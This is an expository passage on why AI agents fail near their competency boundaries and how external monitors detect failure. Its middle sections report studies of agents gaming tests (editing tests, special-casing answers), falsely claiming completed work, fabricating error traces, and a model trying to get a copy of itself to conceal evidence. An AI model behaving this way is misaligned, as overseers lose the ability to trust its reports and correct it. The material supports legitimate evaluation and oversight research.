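Planning makes this problem worse. An agent picks the plan its model rates highest, and a plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose ten routes are equally good, but the estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the route with the highest estimate will look about 15 points better than it is. With 100 routes, the gap grows to about 25 points. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A planner that searches more widely with the same flawed model can therefore become more overconfident.

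One common remedy is to carry out only the first step or two of a plan, observe the result and plan again. This prevents prediction errors from building up over the whole task, but it can't undo a commitment the agent has already made, such as driving onto a long bridge with no exit. It also doesn't help if the observations are wrong. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-GAUGE* that an early perception error can make a robot misjudge where its target is, which shifts every later movement.

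Learning to predict the world doesn't guarantee robustness either. WorldVLA, one of the models Fei and colleagues tested, learns to predict the next camera image as well as to choose actions. When the experimenters changed the textures of the table and surroundings, its success rate fell from 79.1 to 14.5 per cent. The same change reduced the success rate of another model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 95.3 to 92.5 per cent in a version that, like WorldVLA, had only a fixed camera. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting images made WorldVLA less robust.

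### Copying an expert

Many robots learn by imitation instead of following an explicit plan. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, a program learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of the expert at work. If the task is driving, the recordings mostly contain situations that a competent driver gets into. Once the program drifts toward the kerb, it is in a situation that the expert rarely met, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

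In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. If the learner chooses the wrong action on a fraction ε of the steps in situations that the expert visits, and each step adds at most one point of loss, then over T steps its total loss can exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of εT². This result accounts for how much the learner loses after a mistake, whereas multiplying per-step reliabilities gives only the chance of completing a long task without one.

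Suppose a learner leaves the expert's path on one step in 1,000, never returns, and loses one point on every step from then on. It loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and 19 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. If it returned to the path after each mistake, it would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. The loss can't keep growing quadratically, because the learner loses at most one point per step.

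Ross and Bagnell found a problem with only three states in which the cost does grow this fast (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The best-known remedy is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner gets into with the correct action, and the learner also trains on these labels, which gives it examples of how to get back from the kerb.

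DAgger's guarantee depends on what Foster and colleagues call recoverability, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that amount stays small however long the task is, the total loss grows in proportion to the task's length, T, instead of T². If the mistake is irreversible, such as losing the cargo to the gang, the guarantee may still only limit the loss to growth in proportion to T².

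Foster and colleagues also showed that behaviour cloning often needs no such help. They analysed a version that trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the total loss grows in proportion to T. Under this analysis, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many demonstrations to keep the total loss the same, compared with 100 times as many under the older analysis.

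A long demonstration gives the learner many chances to see a bad rule depart from the expert. Suppose the learner is choosing among a fixed set of driving rules, and one of them would depart from the expert somewhere on 5 per cent of the expert's runs. The chance that this rule agrees with the expert throughout 100 demonstrations is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, whether each run has ten steps or 10,000. The learner can therefore limit the chance of a departure anywhere in the run, instead of limiting it separately for each step.

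This argument requires the candidates to include the expert's own rule, and the same rule to apply at every step. If the learner has to find a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the learner's loss as a share of the possible reward. Simplified tests on generating text gave broadly similar results.

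The worst case is much worse when the learner outputs continuous values, such as steering angles or motor forces. A learner that chooses among four turns can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs an angle will nearly always be slightly off, so its error can't be measured by counting exact matches. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the error during a run can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's recordings. If each step enlarges an error by 10 per cent, an error of 1 centimetre becomes 1.2 metres after 50 steps and 138 metres after 100.

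This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections work there but would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate either expert poorly, and any smooth policy that imitates well destabilises one of the systems. In a simulation based on this idea, applying random controls or none produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

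The result for stable systems covers only learners whose action changes smoothly with the situation, apart from random noise that is the same everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy, which can produce several distinct actions in the same situation, reduced the error in their simulation. Committing to four or eight actions at a time without observing the results reduced it further, contrary to the advice to replan often. When the learned corrections cause the error, applying them less often gives a stable system time to settle, but in an unstable system the error would grow between observations.

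If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. Plain behaviour cloning does work if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. These are worst-case results, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments showed no such growth even though it also had continuous actions. The theorem shows that a low error on recordings can't guarantee a safe run, but it doesn't show that most robots will fail this way.

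### Testing several disturbances at once

Most tests change one condition at a time. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) makes this criticism of existing tests of language-model agents. Such tests can't show what happens when two conditions change together, because the effects can combine in several ways. Suppose one disturbance reduces the success rate from 100 to 80 per cent and another reduces it from 100 to 60. If their effects multiply, the success rate under both is 48 per cent. If the losses add, it is 40 per cent. If the worse disturbance masks the other, it is 60 per cent.

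To compare these possibilities for OpenVLA-OFT, we can use data from Fei and colleagues, who ran it 2,000 times under each of six disturbances and each of the 15 pairs. The table compares the results for four of these pairs with predictions calculated from the single-disturbance results and the model's undisturbed success rate of 97.1 per cent.

| Disturbances | Measured success | If one masks the other | If effects multiply | If losses add |
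|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera position | 38% | 57% | 51% | 46% |
| Background and image noise | 51% | 72% | 63% | 60% |
| Object layout and lighting | 57% | 72% | 61% | 57% |
| Camera position and arm's starting position | 19% | 39% | 23% | 0% |

All 15 pairs did worse than multiplication predicts, and seven did worse than addition predicts. No pair showed complete masking. Fei and colleagues' significance test, in effect a test of the multiplication rule, rejected that rule for 12 pairs at the 5 per cent level. The undisturbed rate comes from a separate part of the study, but all 15 pairs would still do worse than multiplication predicts if that rate were 100 per cent. The comparison with addition is more sensitive to the undisturbed rate.

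Changing the background alone did little harm, reducing success to 86 per cent, but it did much more when the camera had also moved. Fei and colleagues suggest that simultaneous changes interfere with each other inside the model. Alternatively, the model may normally be able to compensate for one change by relying on something that the other change removes.

The capacity-demand model errs in the other direction, predicting too little success for all 15 pairs. It converts each success rate into a margin, measured in standard deviations. The undisturbed model has a margin of 1.90, which the new background reduces by 0.83 and the moved camera by 1.71. Together they would leave a margin of −0.64, or 26 per cent success, but the robot succeeded 38 per cent of the time. The predictions are probably too low because some tasks are more fragile than others. If both disturbances mostly cause failures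 on the same fragile tasks, their effects partly overlap, and the robot can still complete the sturdier tasks.

An agent can seem robust to a change in an input because it ignores that input. Fei and colleagues left reworded instructions out of the pairs because the models' apparent robustness to them was misleading in this way. When an instruction named a different object, the robot usually still picked up the original one, and success fell nearly to zero.

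Xiao and colleagues tested 12 robot models under combinations of two, four and eight disturbances, and measured how much of its undisturbed performance each model kept. The average was 16.5 per cent under two disturbances, 8.5 per cent under four and 2.9 per cent under eight. These figures don't measure the harm done by each extra disturbance, because the researchers had picked combinations that were especially damaging to two of the models, and the larger sets did not simply add to the smaller ones. The pair consisted of noise in the robot's movements and a changed starting position, but neither larger set included the changed starting position. X-VLA kept 52.4 per cent under the pair, the best result of all, but only 3.5 per cent under the set of four.

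*ToolRobustBench* (2026) also reports that, for language-model agents that use software tools, pairs of disturbances often do more damage than tests of each disturbance alone predict. Pairs with misleading tool results were particularly harmful. One pair combined easily confused tools with competing evidence, which led agents to give the tools wrong inputs. But the researchers excluded pairs that drove success close to zero and many in which one disturbance could hide the other. For example, if a tool returns an error message instead of a result, there is no result to corrupt. Their five pairs therefore can't show how common such masking is.

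Training on varied conditions helps mainly with the conditions it covers. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under six kinds of change, including new camera positions but not new starting positions for the arm. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but its success rate with a changed starting position rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

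Xiao and colleagues found that training on combined disturbances can improve robustness more than training on separate ones. Training a model called π0.5 on their set of four disturbances raised its robustness score under that set by 31.8 points in new scenarios. Training it on Fei and colleagues' single-disturbance data raised the score by 10.9 points, although that data contained more successful runs. The test used only 11 scenarios and the same four kinds of disturbance as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model would be more robust to a combination that wasn't in its training data.

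## What agents do when a task is beyond them

Broader training extends an agent's competency boundary, but some tasks will always lie outside it. When an agent fails at one of these tasks, the harm depends partly on whether anyone notices. The table lists six ways an agent can fail, using the doughnut truck as the example.

| Response | Example | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | The agent stays at the depot and reports that no route is safe | The report |
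| Asks for help | It asks whether it may arrive late | The question |
| Visible error | The planning program crashes | An error message and a parked truck |
| Plausible wrong result | The truck delivers to a shop of the same name in another town | A normal delivery, until a customer complains |
| False report of success | The agent records a delivery after the gang has taken the cargo | A normal delivery, although the truck's log contradicts it |
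| Meets the letter of the test | Judged only on arrival time, it leaves the cargo behind to travel faster | A good score, although the log shows an empty truck |

A supervisor will notice when an agent stops, asks or crashes, even without checking for problems. A false report or a gamed test leaves evidence that can be found only by reading the log. A plausible wrong result may not leave any evidence in the log, because the agent may have done exactly what it reported, so finding the mistake takes an independent check of the result. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) calls this "silent semantic failure" in coding, where the agent confidently submits a repair that fails the tests. The rate was as high as 80 per cent, and of GPT-5 and Gemini, the model that submitted repairs more often was the one whose repairs worked less often.

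*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes agents that invented outside obstacles when no reply could satisfy all their rules at once. In one test, a user threatened a banking assistant built on GPT-4o, and it printed fake error traces, complete with memory addresses, that would have led someone reading only the conversation to think the software had crashed.

### Reports of success

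False reports can be common even when the task is feasible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. Every model could hold all the files in its working space at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's tools returned at least one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs.

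A separate language model then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had read. Of the 774 reports on incomplete reviews, 409 described the review as complete, 213 did not mention the unread files and 152 disclosed them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

Models misled readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and disclosed that the review was incomplete in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but failed to disclose that the review was incomplete in another 54. A supervisor who checked only for false claims would prefer Grok-4.6, although it misled readers more often.

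Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, compared their final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. For example, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that every citation resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 339 false or unsupported claims and found that 69.3 per cent overstated success, sometimes alongside real edits and passing checks. This figure covers only false or unsupported claims, so it doesn't measure how often agents make them.

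One developer's small experiment suggests that browser agents may be better at reporting conspicuous obstacles than subtle mistakes. In 160 runs on four tasks, two models falsely reported success 91 times and never reported that they had failed. But when the developer logged the agent out partway through a task, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. However, the developer designed, ran and checked the experiment alone, and another model's failure rate on a single task ranged from 10 to 60 per cent between sessions.

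### Tasks with no honest solution

When researchers give an agent a task that nobody could complete, they know that it cannot have succeeded. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, any success the agent reports must then come from a shortcut. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) used disabled tools and missing files to test whether agents would admit that they could not do what the user asked. According to Smyth and colleagues, agents in such tests can conceal the obstacle and report success.

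*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changed a single expected value, so that a test might require 3 where the correct answer was 2. The "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told the agent not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flaw in them. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate served as the cheating rate.

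GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one-off tasks based on repairs to real software, and on 54 per cent of conflicting ones. On self-contained programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9 per cent of one-off tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, treated a value as equal to any text, or counted how many times the test had called it to give a different answer the second time.

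Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the self-contained problems. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 per cent of the conflicting versions. The strictest instructions reduced this to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. The loosest wording asked the models to "pass all tests", which could have excused some of the cheating, but both models' rates stayed at 85 per cent or higher when that request was removed. Stricter wording had less effect on the repairs to real software, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50.

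Some models cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved ordinary performance, but it did not prevent the other kinds of cheating.

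Reviewers could miss the cheating even though the evidence was in the code. Zhong and colleagues used language models as reviewers, and these caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on self-contained problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software repairs. In one case, the reviewer accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that it was keeping the program compatible with older settings. The researchers could not tell whether the explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

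### Three estimates for one model

Cheating also makes it hard to estimate how much a model can do. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies forbidden in the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

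The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on how METR counts those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of counting runs in which an agent cheats assumes something different about what would have happened if the agent had followed the rules. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The first figure is right if the agent would have failed all four runs without cheating, and the last is right if it would have completed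 them all.

Discarding runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, as ImpossibleBench had shown. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

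### Stopping and asking

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. They took tasks that three models could complete and removed the software tools that every successful run had used. People checked a sample of 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94 per cent were infeasible. The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

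The share of infeasible tasks on which a model wrongly continued ranged from 23.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 per cent for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Models that did better on the original tasks were not always better at stopping on infeasible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, at 59.6 per cent compared with 51.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, but it wrongly continued on 54.6 per cent of the infeasible ones. A model that always stopped would score perfectly on infeasible tasks, so a fair comparison also needs the rate at which each model stops on tasks it could have done. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent.

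Outside the laboratory, agents stop mostly for more ordinary reasons, such as needing clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted in 7.1 per cent, according to the software company Cosmic.

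Anthropic also had Claude classify why agents stopped in a sample of cases. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Agents also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarify a vague request (13 per cent), request missing credentials or access (12 per cent), and get approval (11 per cent). Only missing access clearly prevents an agent from continuing, and the list doesn't include stopping because a task is too difficult. Users interrupted most often to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions).

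Anthropic interprets the increase in questions as evidence that Claude can tell, to some extent, when it is uncertain, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Some of Anthropic's product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also affect how often Claude asks. To tell whether Claude asks at the right times, researchers would need to know which sessions would have failed without its questions. Asking too often can also cause problems, as when Waymo's cars created a backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

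### Erratic and systematic errors

A supervisor can prepare for a mistake that an agent makes every time, but an agent that fails differently on each attempt is harder to guard against. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error becomes more common as tasks get harder. They ran models repeatedly on the same questions and divided the error into two parts:

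error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

The table applies one version of this measure, based on squared differences, to three imaginary models that answer the same multiple-choice question many times. The options are A to D, and the correct answer is A. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

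| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The best model has the most "incoherent" errors, because it is usually right and its rare mistakes are departures from its normal behaviour.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The same was true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was similar in both groups. Larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions and slightly more erratic on the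 hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* argues that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is a poor guide to danger. A model with tiny errors, nearly all of them from variance, would score as highly incoherent yet might still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The critic added that a small model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, not because it is inclined to do the wrong thing. In the same discussion, the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency between samples and that their blog post overstated some implications. They defended the measure, arguing that erratic errors are at least less likely to add up to a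 consistent harmful plan.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the extra variance comes from the question, not the model. In *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another critic accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

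Other evidence suggests that errors can be systematic. *Confident and Wrong* reports that coding agents repeatedly submitted the same wrong repair. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task mostly either all succeeded or all failed. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because runs that all fail can go wrong in different ways. Whether errors look erratic therefore depends on whether researchers compare final scores or what each run produced.

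The remedy depends on whether the error comes from variance or bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Averaging works for a quiz, where a model can answer the same question several times, but not for a truck journey that ends in a robbery, because the journey can't be undone.

The tasks Hägele and colleagues used also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believed that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right thing. An agent that has learned to pass tests by any means was rewarded for the wrong thing. If it cheats on every impossible task, its error is almost entirely bias. The researchers expect such bias to dominate in capable models whose training rewards the wrong goal.

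### Unable, unwilling or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, has the ability but doesn't use it, or is pursuing something else, such as a passing score. The failure can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers can change one condition and see whether the result changes.

One option is to change the instructions but keep the task the same. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating to 1 per cent without giving it any new skill, so it had already been able to leave an impossible test unsolved. But the stricter instructions also included one to look for flawed tests, so the lower rate doesn't show whether GPT-5 had previously noticed the contradictions and cheated anyway, or had overlooked them and tried to satisfy whatever the tests required.

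In Zhong and colleagues' software repair tasks, agents cheated less on the impossible versions of harder tasks. This counts against inability as the main cause, because agents that cheated when honest work was too hard should have cheated more on those versions. However, cheating also takes skill, since an agent may have to understand a large program before it can find a shortcut. Some agents may have cheated less on hard tasks only because they couldn't work out how.

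Repeated runs can show that an agent has an ability it doesn't always use. In Smyth and colleagues' study, 11 of the 12 models read every file in at least some runs, so an inability to open files doesn't fully explain their incomplete reviews. The models' false claims are harder to explain. An agent could lose track of which files it had read, or training could have taught it that reports of complete work earn better scores. Smyth and colleagues avoided this question by defining an overclaim without reference to intent.

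One success without cheating proves that an agent can do a task, but an agent that always fails may either lack a skill or consistently avoid using it. Both would appear as bias in Hägele and colleagues' measure. A model's written reasoning sometimes helps to tell them apart, and METR had access to it for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR commended OpenAI for not training the model on that reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

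METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model appears to cheat less often, METR would therefore have to ask whether it has stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. According to METR, a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

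## Detecting the limit with external monitors

Agents sometimes report success after failing, so a supervisor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reports. An external monitor is a program, separate from the one that chooses the agent's actions, that raises an alarm when the agent seems likely to fail. It may use the agent's internal calculations, but not its progress reports. The table compares four common kinds of monitor.

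| Monitor | What it takes in | What it computes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-condition check | Readings such as speed, load and temperature | Whether each reading is within its declared limit | Conditions nobody declared, and harmful combinations |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Camera images or other inputs | How different an input is from the training data | Failures on familiar inputs |
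| Conformal prediction | The agent's scored options and a record of past cases | A set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate | Changes in conditions since the record was made |
| Learned failure predictor | Examples of earlier successes and failures | A score for how likely failure is | Kinds of failure that are missing from the examples |

### Checks on declared conditions

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with limits that the designers set in advance. In automated driving, these limits form the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather the system is designed for. For the truck limited to 80 km, 200 kg, 50 km/h and 0 to 30°C, the check needs only four comparisons. It takes almost no computation, and an operator can see exactly why it raised an alarm.

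The main weakness of this kind of check is that it covers only what its designers thought of. MYCIN's check for unknown bacteria, for example, did not flag cholera. This kind of check also treats each limit separately, so a 79 km trip with a 199 kg load at 29°C passes even if nobody has tested the truck that close to all three limits at once.

A robot can cross a limit and still complete its task. A robot with a worn wheel, for example, may still arrive on time. Conlon and colleagues argue that two more elaborate monitors can show that a robot's performance is degrading but don't predict whether its task will fail as a result. One monitor detects departures from the robot's design assumptions, and the other tracks its "vitals" as it works. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a system will do, can connect conditions to outcomes. But Israelsen and colleagues object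 that these methods need strong assumptions about the task and the agent's design, which are hard to justify when either is uncertain.

A check can also fail for the same reason as the system it protects. If a truck can detect fog only through the camera that the fog obscures, the software may read a grey, featureless image as an empty road. A separate sensor that fog affects differently, such as radar, would give the check another source of evidence.

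### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Designers can have a program learn what normal inputs look like and flag anything else, instead of listing the conditions in advance. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One method measures the distance between a new image and the most similar training images. Another estimates how probable the image is, and a third trains several networks separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Designers then choose a threshold, often one that flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs.

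Probability can be a misleading measure of familiarity. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. A simple case shows how this can happen. If each input consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable single input is all zeros. But nearly all real inputs lie at a distance of about 32 from it, because 1,000 small deviations add up. A detector that flags only improbable inputs would accept the all-zero input, even if it came from a disconnected sensor.

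Detectors also have limits that no better method can remove. Every detector accepts some possible inputs and flags the rest. If it accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, some new kind of input could fall entirely within what it accepts, and the detector would miss every case. Lily Zhang and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2021 and concluded that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which new inputs matter. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that detection can't be learned in several broad settings, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They also identified conditions under which it can. These results limit general-purpose detectors much more than a detector built for a known hazard, such as fog.

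Even when designers know the hazard, a detector cannot fully separate safe inputs from hazardous ones if their scores overlap. Suppose the scores for clear and foggy images follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 5 per cent of clear images. The detector then flags 26 per cent of foggy images if the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart, 64 per cent if they are two apart, and 91 per cent if they are three apart.

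### Unfamiliar inputs and incompetent agents

A monitor that detected every unfamiliar input would still miss failures on familiar ones. Some research treats unfamiliarity and failure as nearly the same. *DRARL* (2025), which describes a method for improving driving software, defines the reason for a disengagement (a switch from automated to human driving) as a period of behaviour that the software had rarely encountered before. This definition may help in choosing what to train on next, but it leaves out failures in ordinary traffic.

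An agent can perform well in unfamiliar conditions. New textures on the table and surroundings barely affected one of the robot models that Fei and colleagues tested, so if a monitor had raised an alarm at every new texture, nearly all of its alarms would have been false.

An agent can also fail on inputs it knows well. The doughnut truck, for example, can have a perfect map of a network where the gang always catches it. In Sinha and colleagues' study, models keeping a running total went wrong over long sequences of familiar steps, so a detector that examined each input separately would have found nothing to flag.

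Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar runs can miss many failures and raise mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of 1,000 runs are unfamiliar, and the agent fails on 20 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, there are 20 failures on unfamiliar runs and 18 on familiar ones. The detector would catch 20 of the 38 failures, and 80 of its 100 alarms would be false.

A monitor can instead use the agent's stated confidence, which is supposed to reflect competence rather than familiarity. But confidence becomes less reliable as conditions move away from the training data. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on images and other data, and made the images progressively more corrupted. Calibration generally got worse with every method as the corruption increased. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit ordinary test data worked well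 on similar data but helped much less under heavy corruption. Groups of separately trained networks deteriorated least. Zhou and colleagues' forecasts for language models showed a milder version of the problem on new benchmarks.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be right. It starts with n past cases in which the right answer is known, called the calibration set. Each case gets a score for how badly the agent did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. To be right at a rate of 1 − α, the method puts the scores in order and takes the one at position

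k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That score becomes the threshold q. For a new case, the method outputs every answer whose score is at most q. The resulting set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the new and old cases would not change their joint probability. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the right answer's score has at least a 90 in 100 chance of being no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the agent is badly calibrated, but a poor agent produces larger sets.

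A guarantee of 90 per cent coverage requires at least nine past cases, and a guarantee of 99 per cent requires at least 99. The guaranteed coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With a 90 per cent target, a particular set of 99 cases will typically give coverage between about 87 and 93 per cent.

Allen Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction in 2023 for KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should detect that the instruction is ambiguous. A language model lists possible next steps as multiple-choice options and assigns a probability to each. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks for help if there are several.

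If q is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, it keeps both and asks which to use. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on the correct step with the lowest probability in each sequence. If they had instead set 90 per cent coverage for each step separately, the robot's options would include the correct one at all of ten independent steps only 35 per cent of the time.

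The guarantee applies to all instructions together, not specifically to those on which the robot acts alone. Out of 100 instructions, the robot might ask about 60 and get them all right, but act alone on the other 40 and get 10 wrong. Its coverage is the promised 90 per cent, but a quarter of its unassisted actions are mistakes. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks, so a robot that always asked would also satisfy it.

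Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail at a competency boundary, because conditions there often differ from those in the record. Suppose a truck's position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A band extending 1.64 metres on either side of its estimated position covers the true position 90 per cent of the time. If fog doubles the standard deviation, the same band covers it only 59 per cent of the time, and nothing in the output shows the drop.

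Researchers have found partial remedies. If they know how the new conditions differ from the old ones, they can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 to adjust the method as results come in, with

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)),

where error(t) is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. After a miss, the next set gets larger. The share of misses then approaches α in the long run, even if conditions keep changing. But this requires the system to learn the right answer soon after each prediction, and the first misses in a new fog bank still happen.

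### Learning from past failures

A failure predictor learns directly from examples of success and failure, so it doesn't have to infer the risk of failure from how unfamiliar a situation is. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, started from the idea that driving software may fail more often at complex junctions, in heavy traffic or in bad weather. They trained a camera-based driving model, recorded where its predictions differed from what human drivers did, and trained a program to predict those differences from the scene so that it could alert the driver early.

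Comparing the software's choices with a human driver's gives researchers a measurement at every moment of a drive, so they don't have to wait for crashes. But a difference isn't always a failure. If the human turned left and the software would have gone straight on, both choices may have been safe.

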